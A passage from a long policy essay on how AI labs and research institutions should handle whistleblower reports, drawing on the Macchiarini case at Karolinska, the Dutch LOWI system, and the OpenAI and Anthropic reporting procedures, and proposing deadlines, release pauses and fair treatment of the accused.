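An ombuds could find out which effect is larger by asking each visitor, at the start and at the end, whether they plan to report. Suppose 20 people with serious concerns visit in a year, and five of them arrive planning to report. If two of the five change their minds and six of the other 15 decide to report, the lab receives nine reports instead of five. The ombuds could publish these totals without naming anyone. A fall from five to two would be a warning that the office was suppressing reports, although some visitors might have learned that they had misread the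 evidence.

A lab should also limit what its ombuds can settle. Mediation suits a dispute over first authorship because everyone affected can take part. When the concern is fabricated data or a dangerous model, the patients or users who might be harmed are not there to object, so the ombuds should help the visitor decide how to report it and should refuse to negotiate a private agreement.

### An imminent danger and a request for silence

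Suppose an engineer tells the lab's ombuds that a test has shown a model gives detailed help with making a dangerous virus, and that the company will release the model tomorrow morning. Only three people have seen the result. The engineer asks the ombuds to tell no one.

The ombuds would first try to get the engineer's agreement, either to report the result or to let the ombuds pass it on without the engineer's name. If the engineer refuses, the ombuds "may" disclose what is necessary under the current standards if silence could result in an imminent risk of serious harm. The harm here is certainly serious but less clearly imminent, because someone might need months to make use of the model's help. But if the lab is publishing the model for anyone to download, an ombuds should treat the harm as imminent, because the lab can't take the model back and tomorrow morning is the last chance to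 prevent the harm.

North Dakota State University's version of the rule makes an exception for an imminent risk of physical harm, which would probably cover the virus but not a model that lets criminals empty people's bank accounts. Because the association's standard uses the word "may", an ombuds who stayed silent about the virus would not have broken it. A lab could list in the ombuds's charter a few dangers that the ombuds must disclose. This would keep some people away, so the list should be short, and the ombuds should read it to visitors before they describe their concern.

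The ombuds should disclose as little as possible. The head of safety needs to know about the test result but not who revealed it. With only three possible sources, the name may be easy to guess, so the engineer needs protection from retaliation as soon as the ombuds speaks.

A slower danger is harder for an ombuds to handle. Suppose the engineer says the lab has monitored its models poorly for months, and no particular disaster is close. The exception for imminent harm does not apply, but the standards let an ombuds raise a systemic problem on their own initiative if they can do so without identifying the visitor. If dozens of people know about the poor monitoring, the ombuds could suggest to an executive that the lab review it. If only three people know, raising it might expose the engineer, so the ombuds would have to stay silent until the engineer agreed. A compliance officer told the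 same thing could open a case either way.

### What an ombuds could add at an AI lab

Lab employees have reason to want advice that leaves no record. AIWI found that some suspect reporting would achieve nothing or even be a trap. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report internally. An ombuds could explain the reporting policy without adding anyone's name to a training record. These conversations should happen in person or on private telephones, because an email on a company account creates a record the ombuds does not control.

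An AI lab should pay its ombuds in cash, without the shares that most of its staff receive. An ombuds must have no stake in the outcome, and a shareholder could lose money if a visitor's concern delays a release. The lab should also offer a long contract that executives can't end on their own. Ombuds Blog's *New Report Outlines Reforms for UN Ombuds Network* (2025) lists short-term contracts among the concerns about independence raised in a review of that network. An ombuds who hopes for renewal has reason to avoid displeasing the people who decide on it.

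Few ombuds could judge whether a failed test means a model is dangerous. The lab could let them consult an outside technical expert without revealing who raised the question. That would help an engineer who is unsure whether a result is alarming or the test is faulty, and who wants to find out without accusing a colleague.

Staff can also get advice outside their company. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, lets people store information in an encrypted digital safe and looks for others who have raised similar concerns. An employee can also hire a lawyer. These advisers do not depend on the lab for their pay, but they have no right to question its executives about what happened to a test.

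Seeking outside advice can be risky, since the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired centres on contact with outsiders. An engineer can reduce this risk by asking hypothetical questions, as a postdoc might with an integrity officer, but some technical questions make no sense without the details. A lab could solve this by naming several independent advisers, bound to secrecy, with whom staff may share confidential information.

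OpenAI reportedly ignored employees' emails about poor monitoring. An ombuds would have been less useful to these employees because they had already decided to speak up. The ombuds could have told them where to go next or, with their permission, asked a senior executive for an answer, but could not have ordered anyone to fix the monitoring.

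## Who investigates, and how independent they are

An investigator is independent if people with a stake in the result can't control the investigation. To judge this, it helps to ask who appoints the investigator, who pays them, who can overrule the finding, and who sees it. An investigator may be independent in some of these ways but not others, so you can't tell much about their independence from the word "external".

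Being paid by the organization under investigation threatens an investigator's independence mainly when that organization can take the pay away. A judge who hears a case against the government draws a government salary, but ministers can't cut the salary, choose the judge or rewrite the judgment. If a lab's chief lawyer hires an outside firm to look into a complaint about a rushed release, the firm is far less independent, because the lawyer chooses and pays it, can reject its conclusions and can keep its report secret.

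The tests measure how easily someone with a stake in a finding could change or bury it. They don't measure whether the finding is right, since an independent investigator can misread the data and an employee whose career is at risk can still report the truth.

### How Karolinska cleared Paolo Macchiarini

Karolinska Institutet, a state-run medical university in Sweden, recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini as a visiting professor in 2010. He also worked at Karolinska University Hospital, where in 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients artificial windpipes coated with stem cells. One patient died within months, another in January 2014 and the last in 2017. The hospital stopped the operations in 2013, according to the institute's own timeline, *The Macchiarini case*.

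Between June and September 2014, four doctors at the hospital complained to the institute about seven of Macchiarini's papers. One paper described an artificial gullet in rats. The other six described the windpipe operations, and the doctors said the papers' accounts of the patients' progress did not match the medical records. Three of the doctors had co-authored some of the papers. In November the institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor from Uppsala University, to examine the complaints, and on 13 May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct.

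Macchiarini and his co-authors replied with more than 1,000 pages of comments and documents. On 28 August 2015 the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, cleared him of misconduct but found flaws in the papers. Hamsten said Gerdin had lacked important data on the condition of two patients before and after surgery (Karolinska Institutet, 2015). The institute did not examine whether Macchiarini had needed ethical approval for the operations, because the definition of misconduct it used did not cover that.

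Hamsten never asked Gerdin to assess the new evidence, though such evidence can be a good reason to reject an investigator's finding. In December 2015 Gerdin reviewed it on his own initiative and stood by his conclusion. The institute's board later commissioned an inquiry led by Sten Heckscher, a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court. Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016), in *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, criticised Hamsten for not consulting Gerdin and called his decision poorly justified. They also found that the institute had apparently not given Gerdin everything he asked for. The institute sent none of the six misconduct cases it received against Macchiarini to the national ethics board, although the rules directed it to.

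Gerdin was more independent than his appointment and pay suggest. The institute chose him and presumably paid him, but he had no post there to lose, and he reached a finding it did not want. The weak point was that Hamsten could overrule him. According to Heckscher and colleagues, Hamsten had actively helped prepare the extension of Macchiarini's contract in 2013 and had made clear he wanted to create a permanent professorship for him. A finding of misconduct would have reflected badly on Hamsten's judgement.

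The institute did well on the last test. It published both Gerdin's statement and Hamsten's decision, so anyone who reads Swedish can compare them. Outsiders could also act without waiting for the institute. The Swedish Research Council suspended Macchiarini's funding less than six weeks after Gerdin reported.

The institute changed course only after Swedish Television broadcast a documentary about Macchiarini's patients in January 2016. Hamsten resigned in February, and his acting successor reopened the case and sent the seven papers to the national ethics board's expert group on misconduct. In December 2016 the institute found misconduct in the rat paper. On 25 June 2018, four years after the doctors first complained, it overturned the rest of the 2015 decision. It found that the papers contained fabricated and distorted descriptions of the patients and that ethical approvals were missing,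 an issue it had declined to examine in 2015. In 2023 an appeal court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for aggravated assault on the three patients.

### How Karolinska judged the doctors who complained

The 2018 decision also faulted some of the whistleblowers, even though their complaints had been correct. Karolinska Institutet announced in *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018) that seven of the 43 authors were responsible for misconduct, 31 were blameworthy and five were neither. One of the seven was Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, who had complained in 2014. The institute's new head, Ole Petter Ottersen, praised the four whistleblowers but said that a whistleblower who had co-authored a paper could not escape responsibility for it by reporting it.

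Grinnemo had been investigated before. In April 2014, two months before the doctors' first complaint, someone reported him for using data from Macchiarini's group in a grant application without permission. In 2015 Hamsten found that he had been careless. The institute withdrew that finding in March 2017 (Karolinska Institutet, 2017), and 15 months later it found him guilty of misconduct in the Macchiarini papers.

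Swedish law did not allow an appeal against the 2018 decision. Grinnemo and three other researchers appealed anyway, lost in the Swedish courts, and complained to the European Court of Human Rights that no court had examined their case. They claimed that the decision had damaged their reputations and their chances of winning grants and publishing, according to the summary in the court's *Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Others against Sweden* (2023). In *The Applicants' Reply to the Government's Observations on the Admissibility and Merits* (2024), their law firm, Centrum för rättvisa, accuses the institute of retaliating against them while acting as "prosecutor and judge in its own case".

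The outside expert group had wanted to hold every author responsible, but the institute was more lenient with most of the whistleblowers who were authors and with most of their co-authors. That is hard to reconcile with the charge of retaliation. The complaint about procedure is stronger. In 2015 one official with a stake in the result could reject a finding of misconduct, and in 2018 an institution with its own reputation at stake could make findings against its critics that no court would examine. A right of appeal would have helped different people in each case.

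### What national bodies do differently

Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case has changed KI* lists reforms the institute began in 2016, partly on Heckscher's recommendations. Sweden made a larger change by taking decisions on misconduct away from universities. Since 2020, universities have had to hand suspected cases to a national board. Denmark and the Netherlands also have national bodies, but with different powers.

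| System | Who investigates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden until 2019 | The university, with outside advice if it wants | The university |
| Sweden since 2020 | The national board | The national board |
| Denmark | The national board, after the university passes on the case | The national board |
| Netherlands | A committee of the university, then a national board if someone asks | The university |

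In the Netherlands, the university controls the first stage of an investigation. Under the University of Twente's *Complaints procedure scientific integrity* (2024), for example, the executive board sets up the committee that hears complaints. The university's board then makes a provisional decision, and someone who disagrees can take it to the Netherlands Board on Research Integrity (LOWI). According to ENRIO's *Netherlands Board on Research Integrity (LOWI)*, LOWI reviews both the procedure and the substance, and it can also review a university's written refusal to decide. But LOWI only advises, and the university's board makes the final ruling, as LOWI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) explains.

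LOWI does well on appointment because the university under review does not choose its members. The country's academy of sciences, its main research funder and its association of universities set it up together. Universities as a group have some influence over LOWI, but no single university can replace it with a friendlier reviewer. A Dutch university's board can still overrule the reviewer, as Karolinska could in 2015, but it would have to reject the advice of a standing national body.

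Even under a national system, much depends on the university, where somebody has to recognise a case and pass it on. Aalborg University's *AAU Practice Committee Report 2025* covers a Danish case with a 2024 case number at the university and a 2025 case number at the national board, and then describes what followed the board's decision. Unless whistleblowers can go to the board directly, it can't correct a university that never refers cases to it.

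### Whether outside bodies decide differently, faster or more fairly

Outside bodies sometimes reach different conclusions from the institution. Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, fired the microbiologist Rogier Louwen in 2022. Its integrity committee later investigated complaints about two papers on Covid tests that he had co-authored. Erasmus Magazine's *Microbiologist not guilty of violating integrity code after dismissal* reports that LOWI, the Dutch national research integrity board, largely contradicted the committee and found only a minor shortcoming. In Sweden, the labour court ruled that Lund University had not proved misconduct by a researcher it dismissed in 2019. Research Professional News' *University failed to prove misconduct or unsound methods, judgement states* reports that the court awarded her full back pay and 125,000 kronor in damages.

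Other reviews support the institution. Leiden University's committee found that a former employee had breached research integrity, and LOWI confirmed four violations. LOWI noted some procedural flaws but concluded that the committee had investigated with due care, according to Leiden University's *LOWI conclusion* (2020).

These cases show no consistent bias. Outside reviewers were more favorable than the institution to Louwen and the Lund researcher, harsher on Macchiarini's co-authors, and agreed with Leiden. The cases also can't show how often institutions get it wrong, because people mostly ask for a review when they are unhappy with the result. A fair test would be to send a random sample of closed cases to an outside panel that did not know the original decisions. AI labs could do the same with old safety reports.

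There is better evidence that a national body can make decisions more consistent. A single university sees too few cases to notice that it is stricter than others. LOWI's *Annual Report 2023* says that universities had responded differently to well-founded complaints under the same code of conduct, and LOWI has tried to clarify how they should classify breaches.

These cases don't suggest that outside bodies are faster. The Swedish National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (2024) took at least 21 months to decide a liver disease case that Karolinska handed over in March 2022, finding four researchers guilty and 16 not guilty. Karolinska's internal case about experimental treatment with placenta cells took about as long, from April 2016 to February 2018, according to Karolinska Institutet (2018). Follow-up reviews can add more time. When Delft University of Technology asked its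 Integrity Board how well it had handled complaints about a retracted *Nature* paper, the board took almost 13 months to answer, according to TU Delft's dates.

### What insiders do better

Insiders know where the evidence is and can get it the same day. As an outsider, Gerdin depended on the institute for documents, and Heckscher and colleagues found that the institute had trouble supplying them because Macchiarini's group had kept poor records. At first, he also had no access to records from the first patient's doctors in Iceland. Hamsten exaggerated what those records proved, but he was right that Gerdin had not seen them.

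Karolinska's own investigation in 2018 was also more careful than the outside one. It assessed each of the 43 authors' actions separately, while the outside expert group held all of them responsible. Outsiders can be just as careful if they have the time, as the national board was with the 20 researchers in the liver case.

A national office also can't investigate everything. The US Office of Research Integrity received 446 allegations in 2025 and opened 147 cases to oversee, according to ORI (2026). It leaves universities to secure hard drives and interview witnesses, and it would need a far larger staff to do all of that itself.

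All these advantages are greater at an AI lab. Perhaps a dozen people understand a particular safety test, the model's code is secret, and the lab may plan to release the model within days. An outside panel starting from nothing would probably still be negotiating access to the records on release day. But insiders need these advantages only to find the facts, not to decide how the lab should respond. A lab can therefore use its own experts to establish what happened without letting its executives reject the result in private.

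### OpenAI's procedure for misconduct

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. If the allegations are serious enough, it may also notify the Audit Committee. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.

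In the next step, which OpenAI calls "align", the investigator discusses the findings with partners such as human resources and then reports to the appropriate manager "for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". OpenAI promises to send the whistleblower an update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances, and to tell them when it has resolved the issue. For some kinds of concern, it may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

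The 30-day limit applies only to the update, and OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. It could meet the limit by writing on day 29 that the investigation was continuing. Having no deadline is reasonable for a complicated fraud, but a whistleblower who hears only "still in progress" can't tell whether the investigation is careful or stalled.

OpenAI's procedure does poorly on all four tests, as almost any internal procedure would. The company assigns the investigator and pays their salary, and nobody outside the company has to see the result. The conflict check should stop the security team from investigating a complaint about itself. It is less useful when the complaint concerns the chief executive, because every team that could take the case ultimately answers to that person.

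"Alignment on outcome" is the most worrying phrase because "outcome" could include whether misconduct took place. A manager could then reject a finding without answering it, as Hamsten did. If "outcome" means only what happens to the accused, it makes sense to consult a manager. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says managers may not change a factual finding.

Transformer made a related criticism of the 2024 version, which sent reports through the same legal team that would defend the company if the whistleblower sued. The 2026 version improves on this by putting Compliance in charge of the reporting line, but staff can still report to Legal, and Security Legal can still lead an investigation.

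### OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns

When someone escalates an AI safety concern, OpenAI tries to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. Compliance reviews the concern with relevant experts. They may conclude that it raises a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already considered or are considering. Otherwise, they may pass it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says explicitly that this is not a formal investigation.

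The procedure sets no deadline for acknowledging the concern, sending an update or finishing the review. Compliance tells the whistleblower when the review is over and shares the outcome "to the extent appropriate". OpenAI warns that not everyone will be satisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

In the earlier example, an engineer's team skipped a safety evaluation. If the head of research knew about it and approved the release anyway, after a proper meeting, the compliance team could find that the right person had decided with enough information, and close the matter without anyone having asked whether skipping the evaluation was dangerous.

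OpenAI has a fair reason for designing it this way. Many safety concerns are disagreements about how much risk to accept, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule the head of research. Several thousand employees also shouldn't each be able to reopen every decision they dislike. But some concerns are about facts, such as whether the team ran the evaluation or whether executives saw complete results. An investigator can settle those questions without deciding how much risk is too much.

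The engineer may also end up in the wrong procedure. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, which gets an investigation and an update within 30 days, but it lists failure to comply with its safety framework as a safety concern, which gets neither. Someone who knows that a test is missing often can't tell whether a colleague skipped it on purpose. An investigation is meant to find that out, so the lab should investigate before classifying the case.

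The board committee is the most independent body in either procedure, because directors do not report to the executives whose decisions they review. But Compliance chooses whether to send a concern there, and the whistleblower has no right to insist, so the committee may never hear about some problems.

### Anthropic's procedure

Reports under Anthropic's narrower policy go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the president if they concern that officer. The officer's job is to see that the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer therefore already knows which tests the policy requires, and can assess a report of a skipped test with expertise and probably quickly. But a breach may also mean that the officer's own work has failed. If the officer approved a release without noticing that a test was missing, the report arguably concerns the officer even if the engineer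 names only the testing team. Anthropic could send every report about a decision the officer approved to the president.

Anthropic's arrangement is no more independent than OpenAI's in appointment and pay, because the officer and the president both work for the company. Complaints about the officer go to the president, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But the president also has a stake in Anthropic's releases, so a director would be a safer choice.

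In November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, the Future of Life Institute scored how companies investigate reports. On a scale from 0 to 10, Google DeepMind got 3, OpenAI 2, Anthropic and Meta 1 each, and xAI 0. No company received credit for letting people appeal an investigation's outcome. OpenAI's 2026 revision added the two-day acknowledgement but no appeal. AIWI wants companies to publish their appeal processes, their investigation deadlines, and how they guarantee independence.

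### Months for a case, weeks between releases

Karolinska took 14 months to clear Macchiarini. In that time, an AI lab releasing models at a fast pace of four every seven weeks would release about 35.

| Procedure | Time | Releases in that time, at four every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Karolinska, from the doctors' first complaint to the reversal | 48 months | 119 |
| Karolinska's placenta-cell case | 22 months | 55 |
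| US limits for an inquiry and investigation, before extensions | 9 months | 22 |
| OpenAI's update on a misconduct report | 30 days | 2 |

Few labs will keep up such a pace, and many releases are small variants of an earlier model. Even so, a lab that took as long as a university to investigate a safety concern would usually finish long after it had replaced the model.

Misconduct cases are slow partly because they can end careers. The accused needs time to see the evidence and answer it, and an investigator has to establish what each person knew and intended. To decide on a release, a lab only has to know whether there is a serious chance that the model is unsafe, and it can delay the release for a few days to find out without accusing anybody. It should therefore decide on the release before it considers who, if anyone, is to blame.

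### When a release should wait

A lab should delay a release when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of waiting. In symbols, it should wait if:

p × d × H > C × t

Here p is the chance that the concern is correct, d is the chance that a quick check would confirm a correct concern, H is the harm the lab would then prevent, C is the loss from each day's delay, and t is how many days the check takes.

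Suppose, with invented figures, that delay costs $5 million a day, a check takes three days and would confirm a real problem 80 per cent of the time, and releasing a flawed model would do $1 billion of harm. Waiting costs $15 million and, if the engineer is right, prevents an expected $800 million of harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the engineer is right exceeds 15 ÷ 800, or about 2 per cent. If the lab could withdraw the model quickly, so that releasing a flawed one would do only $50 million of harm, the chance would have to exceed 15 ÷ 40, or about 38 per cent. A lab should therefore be much more willing to wait before it publishes a model for anyone to download, because it can't take the model back.

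The team releasing the model should not make this decision, because the lab bears the whole loss from a delay but perhaps only a tenth of the harm, with the rest falling on strangers. By the same arithmetic, a manager who counted only the lab's own losses would not wait unless the chance exceeded 19 per cent. Between 2 and 19 per cent, the manager would release a model that the lab ought to hold back.

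Somebody outside the release team should therefore have the power to stop a release for three days. The board's safety committee could appoint this person for a fixed term and set their pay, so that executives could not dismiss them for delaying a release. Only the committee should be able to lift the pause early, and it should have to give written reasons. The pause should also cover wider use of the model inside the company, since some dangers do not depend on a public release.

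People could abuse this power or use it too often. If six of a lab's 20 reports a year each delayed a release by three days, the lab would lose 18 days, or $90 million on the invented figures. It could limit the cost by requiring a report to identify a particular test, result or safeguard and a serious harm that might follow. A report that nobody ran the virus evaluation on the final version would stop a release, because someone can check that in an afternoon, but a report that the model feels unsafe would not.

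### Who should decide, and by when

The remaining steps can take longer. These deadlines are judgements rather than research findings, but each gives a lab enough time for the task.

| Deadline | What the lab does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Confirms receipt, preserves the test records and asks whether a release is near | Compliance |
| 3 days | Checks the central fact and decides whether the release should wait longer | The reviewer appointed by the board committee |
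| 14 days | Shows the whistleblower the draft findings of fact | The investigator |
| 30 days | Decides what to do about the safety problem and gives reasons | Executives, whom the board committee can overrule |
| 90 days | Completes any misconduct investigation or explains the delay | The investigator |

The first step is to preserve the records, as it is in US universities. This also protects an innocent team, because its logs may be the only proof that it ran the test.

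The whistleblower should see the draft findings because he or she may notice a mistake. If an engineer reports that a team skipped an evaluation, the investigator might find a log of it and conclude that the team ran it, when the log is from an earlier version of the model. The engineer would see that at once. The investigator can remove other people's private information from the draft, and someone who reported anonymously can comment through the reporting tool.

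When the investigation ends, the lab should tell the whistleblower which facts it confirmed, what it decided about the model and why, and how to appeal. It need not reveal how it disciplined a colleague. It would also provide any updates the law requires.

Executives should be able to disagree with an investigator about what to do, but not to change the findings of fact. If new evidence appears, the investigator should respond to it in writing before anyone relies on it, and the board committee should see both the evidence and the response. Under that rule, Hamsten would have had to send the 1,000 pages back to Gerdin in the summer of 2015. When Gerdin reviewed the material that December, he did not change his mind.

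For appeals, labs could set up a joint panel modelled on LOWI, the Dutch appeals body. Each lab would pay a fixed annual share under a contract of several years, so that no lab could punish the panel for a finding by withdrawing its money. The whistleblower or the accused could ask the panel to review a lab's decision, or its refusal to make one. Unlike LOWI's, the panel's findings of fact should be final. Its members would need security clearance from every lab in advance, because arranging access during an appeal would use up the time available.

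A lab will still miss some deadlines, and the whistleblower should not have to follow up. If nobody answers a report on time, the reporting system should automatically send it to the board's safety committee. Under that rule, the warnings about poor monitoring that OpenAI reportedly ignored would have reached the directors if employees had sent them through the system.

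## What counts as a reportable concern, good faith and fairness to the accused

The Online Ethics Center lists Robert Sprague and Roger Boisjoly together as examples of whistleblowers, though they reported different kinds of problems. Sprague reported that another scientist, Stephen Breuning, had fabricated data. Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 he argued against launching Challenger because cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. Managers overruled the engineers, the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

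Sprague accused someone of breaking a rule, and records could show whether the accusation was true. Boisjoly warned that a decision was too risky. He didn't need to accuse anyone of misconduct, and his warning would have been reasonable even if the shuttle had landed safely. Staff at an AI lab may need to make either kind of report.

### Wrongdoing and disputed risk

An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that an AI model, product or decision could cause harm, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. OpenAI uses much the same definition and separates these concerns from misconduct, which covers breaches of law or company policy and workplace health and safety dangers. Its examples of safety concerns include gaps in testing before a launch and weak safeguards against known misuse. Someone could raise most of these without accusing a colleague.

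| | Misconduct allegation | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | An engineer deleted failed test results | The model is too dangerous to release |
| Subject | What a person did | What might happen |
| Useful evidence | Logs, messages and witnesses | Further tests and expert judgement |
| What the lab must decide | Whether the person broke a rule | Whether to change the plan |

OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair to the people who made the decision, because losing an argument about risk isn't evidence that the winners misbehaved. But well-meaning people can debate a release at length and still make a dangerous mistake. An engineer who thinks a release is a dangerous mistake will usually also think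 the reasoning behind it was unsound, so the question about reasoning won't help them much in deciding whether to report it. OpenAI also says that staff should raise decisions that worry them on safety grounds. It would help to add that they can do this without believing that anyone acted badly.

### What good faith requires

A person reports in good faith if they reasonably believe what they report, given what they know at the time, even if they turn out to be wrong. The federal rule on research misconduct, issued by HHS, requires a "reasonable belief in the truth of one's allegation". Under the rule, a person who knows of information that would negate the allegation, or recklessly disregards it, is not acting in good faith. An earlier version, reproduced by FindLaw, based the test on what a reasonable person in the whistleblower's position could have believed. That wording is useful because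 a postdoc sees much less of the evidence than an investigator will, and because "could" allows for reasonable people to disagree.

A whistleblower also doesn't need a pure motive to act in good faith. Under the HHS rule, a committee member influenced by a personal or financial conflict of interest is not acting in good faith, but the rule sets no such condition for whistleblowers. The difference makes sense because a committee member helps decide the case, while a whistleblower only supplies claims that other people will check.

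OpenAI sets a lower bar than HHS. Its staff need only reasonably believe that misconduct "may have occurred", or that a safety concern needs more attention. An engineer who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a team skipped a test can reasonably believe that someone should check, even without believing that the team skipped it.

OpenAI protects reports based on a reasonable belief and doesn't protect reports that people know to be false or misleading, but some reports fit neither description. Suppose an engineer sincerely accuses a colleague of sabotaging a test because the colleague looked nervous that day. The engineer believes the accusation, but the belief isn't reasonable. The lab should decline to open a case on that evidence and explain why, without punishing the engineer. If it punished people for weak reasoning, others would have to guess how much evidence they needed before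 they could safely report a concern.

Labs have to protect people whose reports are mistaken, because most of the warnings worth checking about rare dangers will turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example of a three-day check before a release, waiting was worthwhile if the chance that the engineer was right exceeded about 2 per cent. At that level, 49 of every 50 warnings would be mistaken, and the lab would still want all 50. If it protected only the engineers who proved to be right, probably none of the 50 would report.

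If protection depended on whether the charges were upheld, a whistleblower could also lose it long after making the report. Margot O'Toole, a postdoc, challenged the work of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found misconduct in 1994, but an appeals panel rejected the charges in 1996. Under that rule, O'Toole would have had protection in 1994 and lost it two years later, although her report had not changed.

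### Why a case without a finding isn't a false report

In the mid-1990s, about 70 per cent of the closed cases in the files of the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had ended without a finding of misconduct. The share with findings appears to have been even lower a few years earlier. The National Academies' *Misconduct in Science* (1992) reports that ORI's predecessor examined 174 case files in two years and found evidence of misconduct in fewer than 20. Universities and others were still investigating 56 of the cases, but even if these are excluded, the share is fewer than one in six. The share of all allegations that led to a finding was probably lower again, because universities generally did not have to tell ORI about inquiries that did not lead to a full investigation.

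An accurate report can end without a finding of misconduct, so 70 per cent is not the share of reports that were false. A postdoc might correctly report that a published figure shows the wrong image, and the committee might decide that the author mixed up two files. The case would close without a finding because honest error isn't misconduct, but the report would still be true and the journal should correct the paper. Other reports describe real wrongdoing that the definition of misconduct leaves out. ORI counted people as exonerated even if their institution had disciplined them for other misconduct or for doing their jobs badly.

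The standard of proof also leaves some guilty people without a finding. A committee that thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of fabrication must close the case, because fabrication isn't more likely than not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 cases produce 30 findings, and that in the other 70 the average chance that the accused did it, given the evidence, is 20 per cent. About 14 of those 70 people would be guilty, and no committee could fairly say which.

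Findings can be wrong too. If the committee were 90 per cent sure on average in the 30 cases with findings, about three of those people would be innocent. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1996* counts 74 findings and penalties since 1992. Appeals overturned three, the office withdrew one, and it settled two without a finding after the accused appealed.

An AI lab that publishes the results of its investigations should therefore separate reports it disproved from reports it couldn't prove. If a log shows that a team ran the test, the lab can say so and clear the team completely. If the logs are missing, the lab can say only that the evidence didn't establish a breach. Calling both reports "unsubstantiated" would be unfair to the team in the first case and to the whistleblower in the second.

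### What happened to the exonerated

The Research Triangle Institute (RTI), which surveyed the 68 whistleblowers, also sent questionnaires to exonerated scientists, meaning those whose cases closed without a finding of misconduct. It received 54 back, including the 51 described earlier and three from cases it added late. More than four-fifths of the respondents worked in universities, and about half had tenure.

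Of the 52 people who answered the questions about specific harms, 60 per cent reported at least one. The most common were threats of a lawsuit (37 per cent), further allegations (35 per cent) and ostracism (21 per cent). Nine people, about one in six, had lost a post or been refused a promotion, tenure or a pay rise. Three of them had been fired, even though their institutions had cleared them of every kind of misconduct.

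Most of the exonerated kept their careers. All had jobs when surveyed, 94 per cent were still doing research, and 71 per cent were at the same institution. But 78 per cent said the accusation had harmed their mental health, 48 per cent their physical health and 46 per cent their self-esteem. About 39 per cent thought they probably still carried a stigma.

The exonerated fared worse than the whistleblowers in health and self-esteem. About one in nine of the exonerated said the experience had been good for their self-esteem, compared with one in four whistleblowers. Unlike the accused, whistleblowers chose to act and can take some pride in that. Herbert Needleman, one of ten cleared researchers interviewed for The Scientist's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, said he had "no original ideas" while his case was pending. Most of the ten thought the system presumed guilt too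 readily.

These answers are limited because the survey was small and relied on people's own accounts. Three respondents said their institutions had found them guilty of some other academic or professional misconduct. But a reporting channel has to treat everyone who is accused fairly, without knowing who is guilty.

Seven per cent of tenured respondents reported severe harm, against 28 per cent of those without tenure. RTI concluded that institutions tend to support their own members, especially the most senior. In an AI lab, the accused could be a junior engineer. If a director asked the engineer to skip a test but never put the request in writing, the logs may show only that the engineer skipped it.

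### Restoring a reputation

The regulation in force at the time required institutions to make diligent efforts, as appropriate, to restore the reputations of people whose alleged misconduct was not confirmed. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said their institution had done nothing, in four cases because the respondent had asked it not to act. Only 17 per cent said anyone had consulted them about what to do. A quarter were satisfied with their institution's efforts and 39 per cent were dissatisfied.

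HHS proposed in 2023 to drop the requirement to protect the reputations of people cleared of misconduct, but kept it after universities and researchers objected. The current rule requires "all reasonable and practical efforts, if requested and as appropriate". The "if requested" condition lets people leave the matter alone if they prefer, but it doesn't help those who don't know they can ask. When a lab closes a case, it should ask the person it cleared whether they want this help.

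A lab can keep a list, from the first day of a case, of everyone it tells about the accusation. If the case closes without a finding, the lab can send those people a correction after discussing the wording with the accused. Without the list, it would have to choose between leaving some colleagues with the wrong impression and announcing the accusation to people who had never heard of it.

It is better to prevent the damage than to repair it. Among respondents who thought their institution had done all it could to keep the case confidential, 44 per cent reported harm and none reported severe harm. Everyone who thought it had not done enough reported harm, and nearly half of them reported severe harm. The harm may have caused some of these opinions, since people who have lost a job are more likely to blame their employer for leaks. Still, a lab loses little by telling fewer people and letting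 the accused continue normal work where that is safe.

Exonerated scientists blamed whistleblowers for much of the lesser harm, but they blamed institutional officials in eight of the nine severe cases. A lab can therefore do a lot to protect the accused by restricting its own managers, without restricting whistleblowers. It should bar managers from holding an open or unproved allegation against someone in pay or promotion decisions, just as it bars them from holding a report against the person who made it.

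### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer reports that a team never ran a virus evaluation, because they found no log in the usual folder. The team did run it but stored the log elsewhere. The engineer deserves full protection, because the belief was reasonable when they reported it. The lab should show them the log and tell everyone who heard the accusation that the team ran the evaluation. If the engineer sees the log, has no reason to doubt it and keeps accusing the team, the later accusations are not in good faith, but the original report remains protected.

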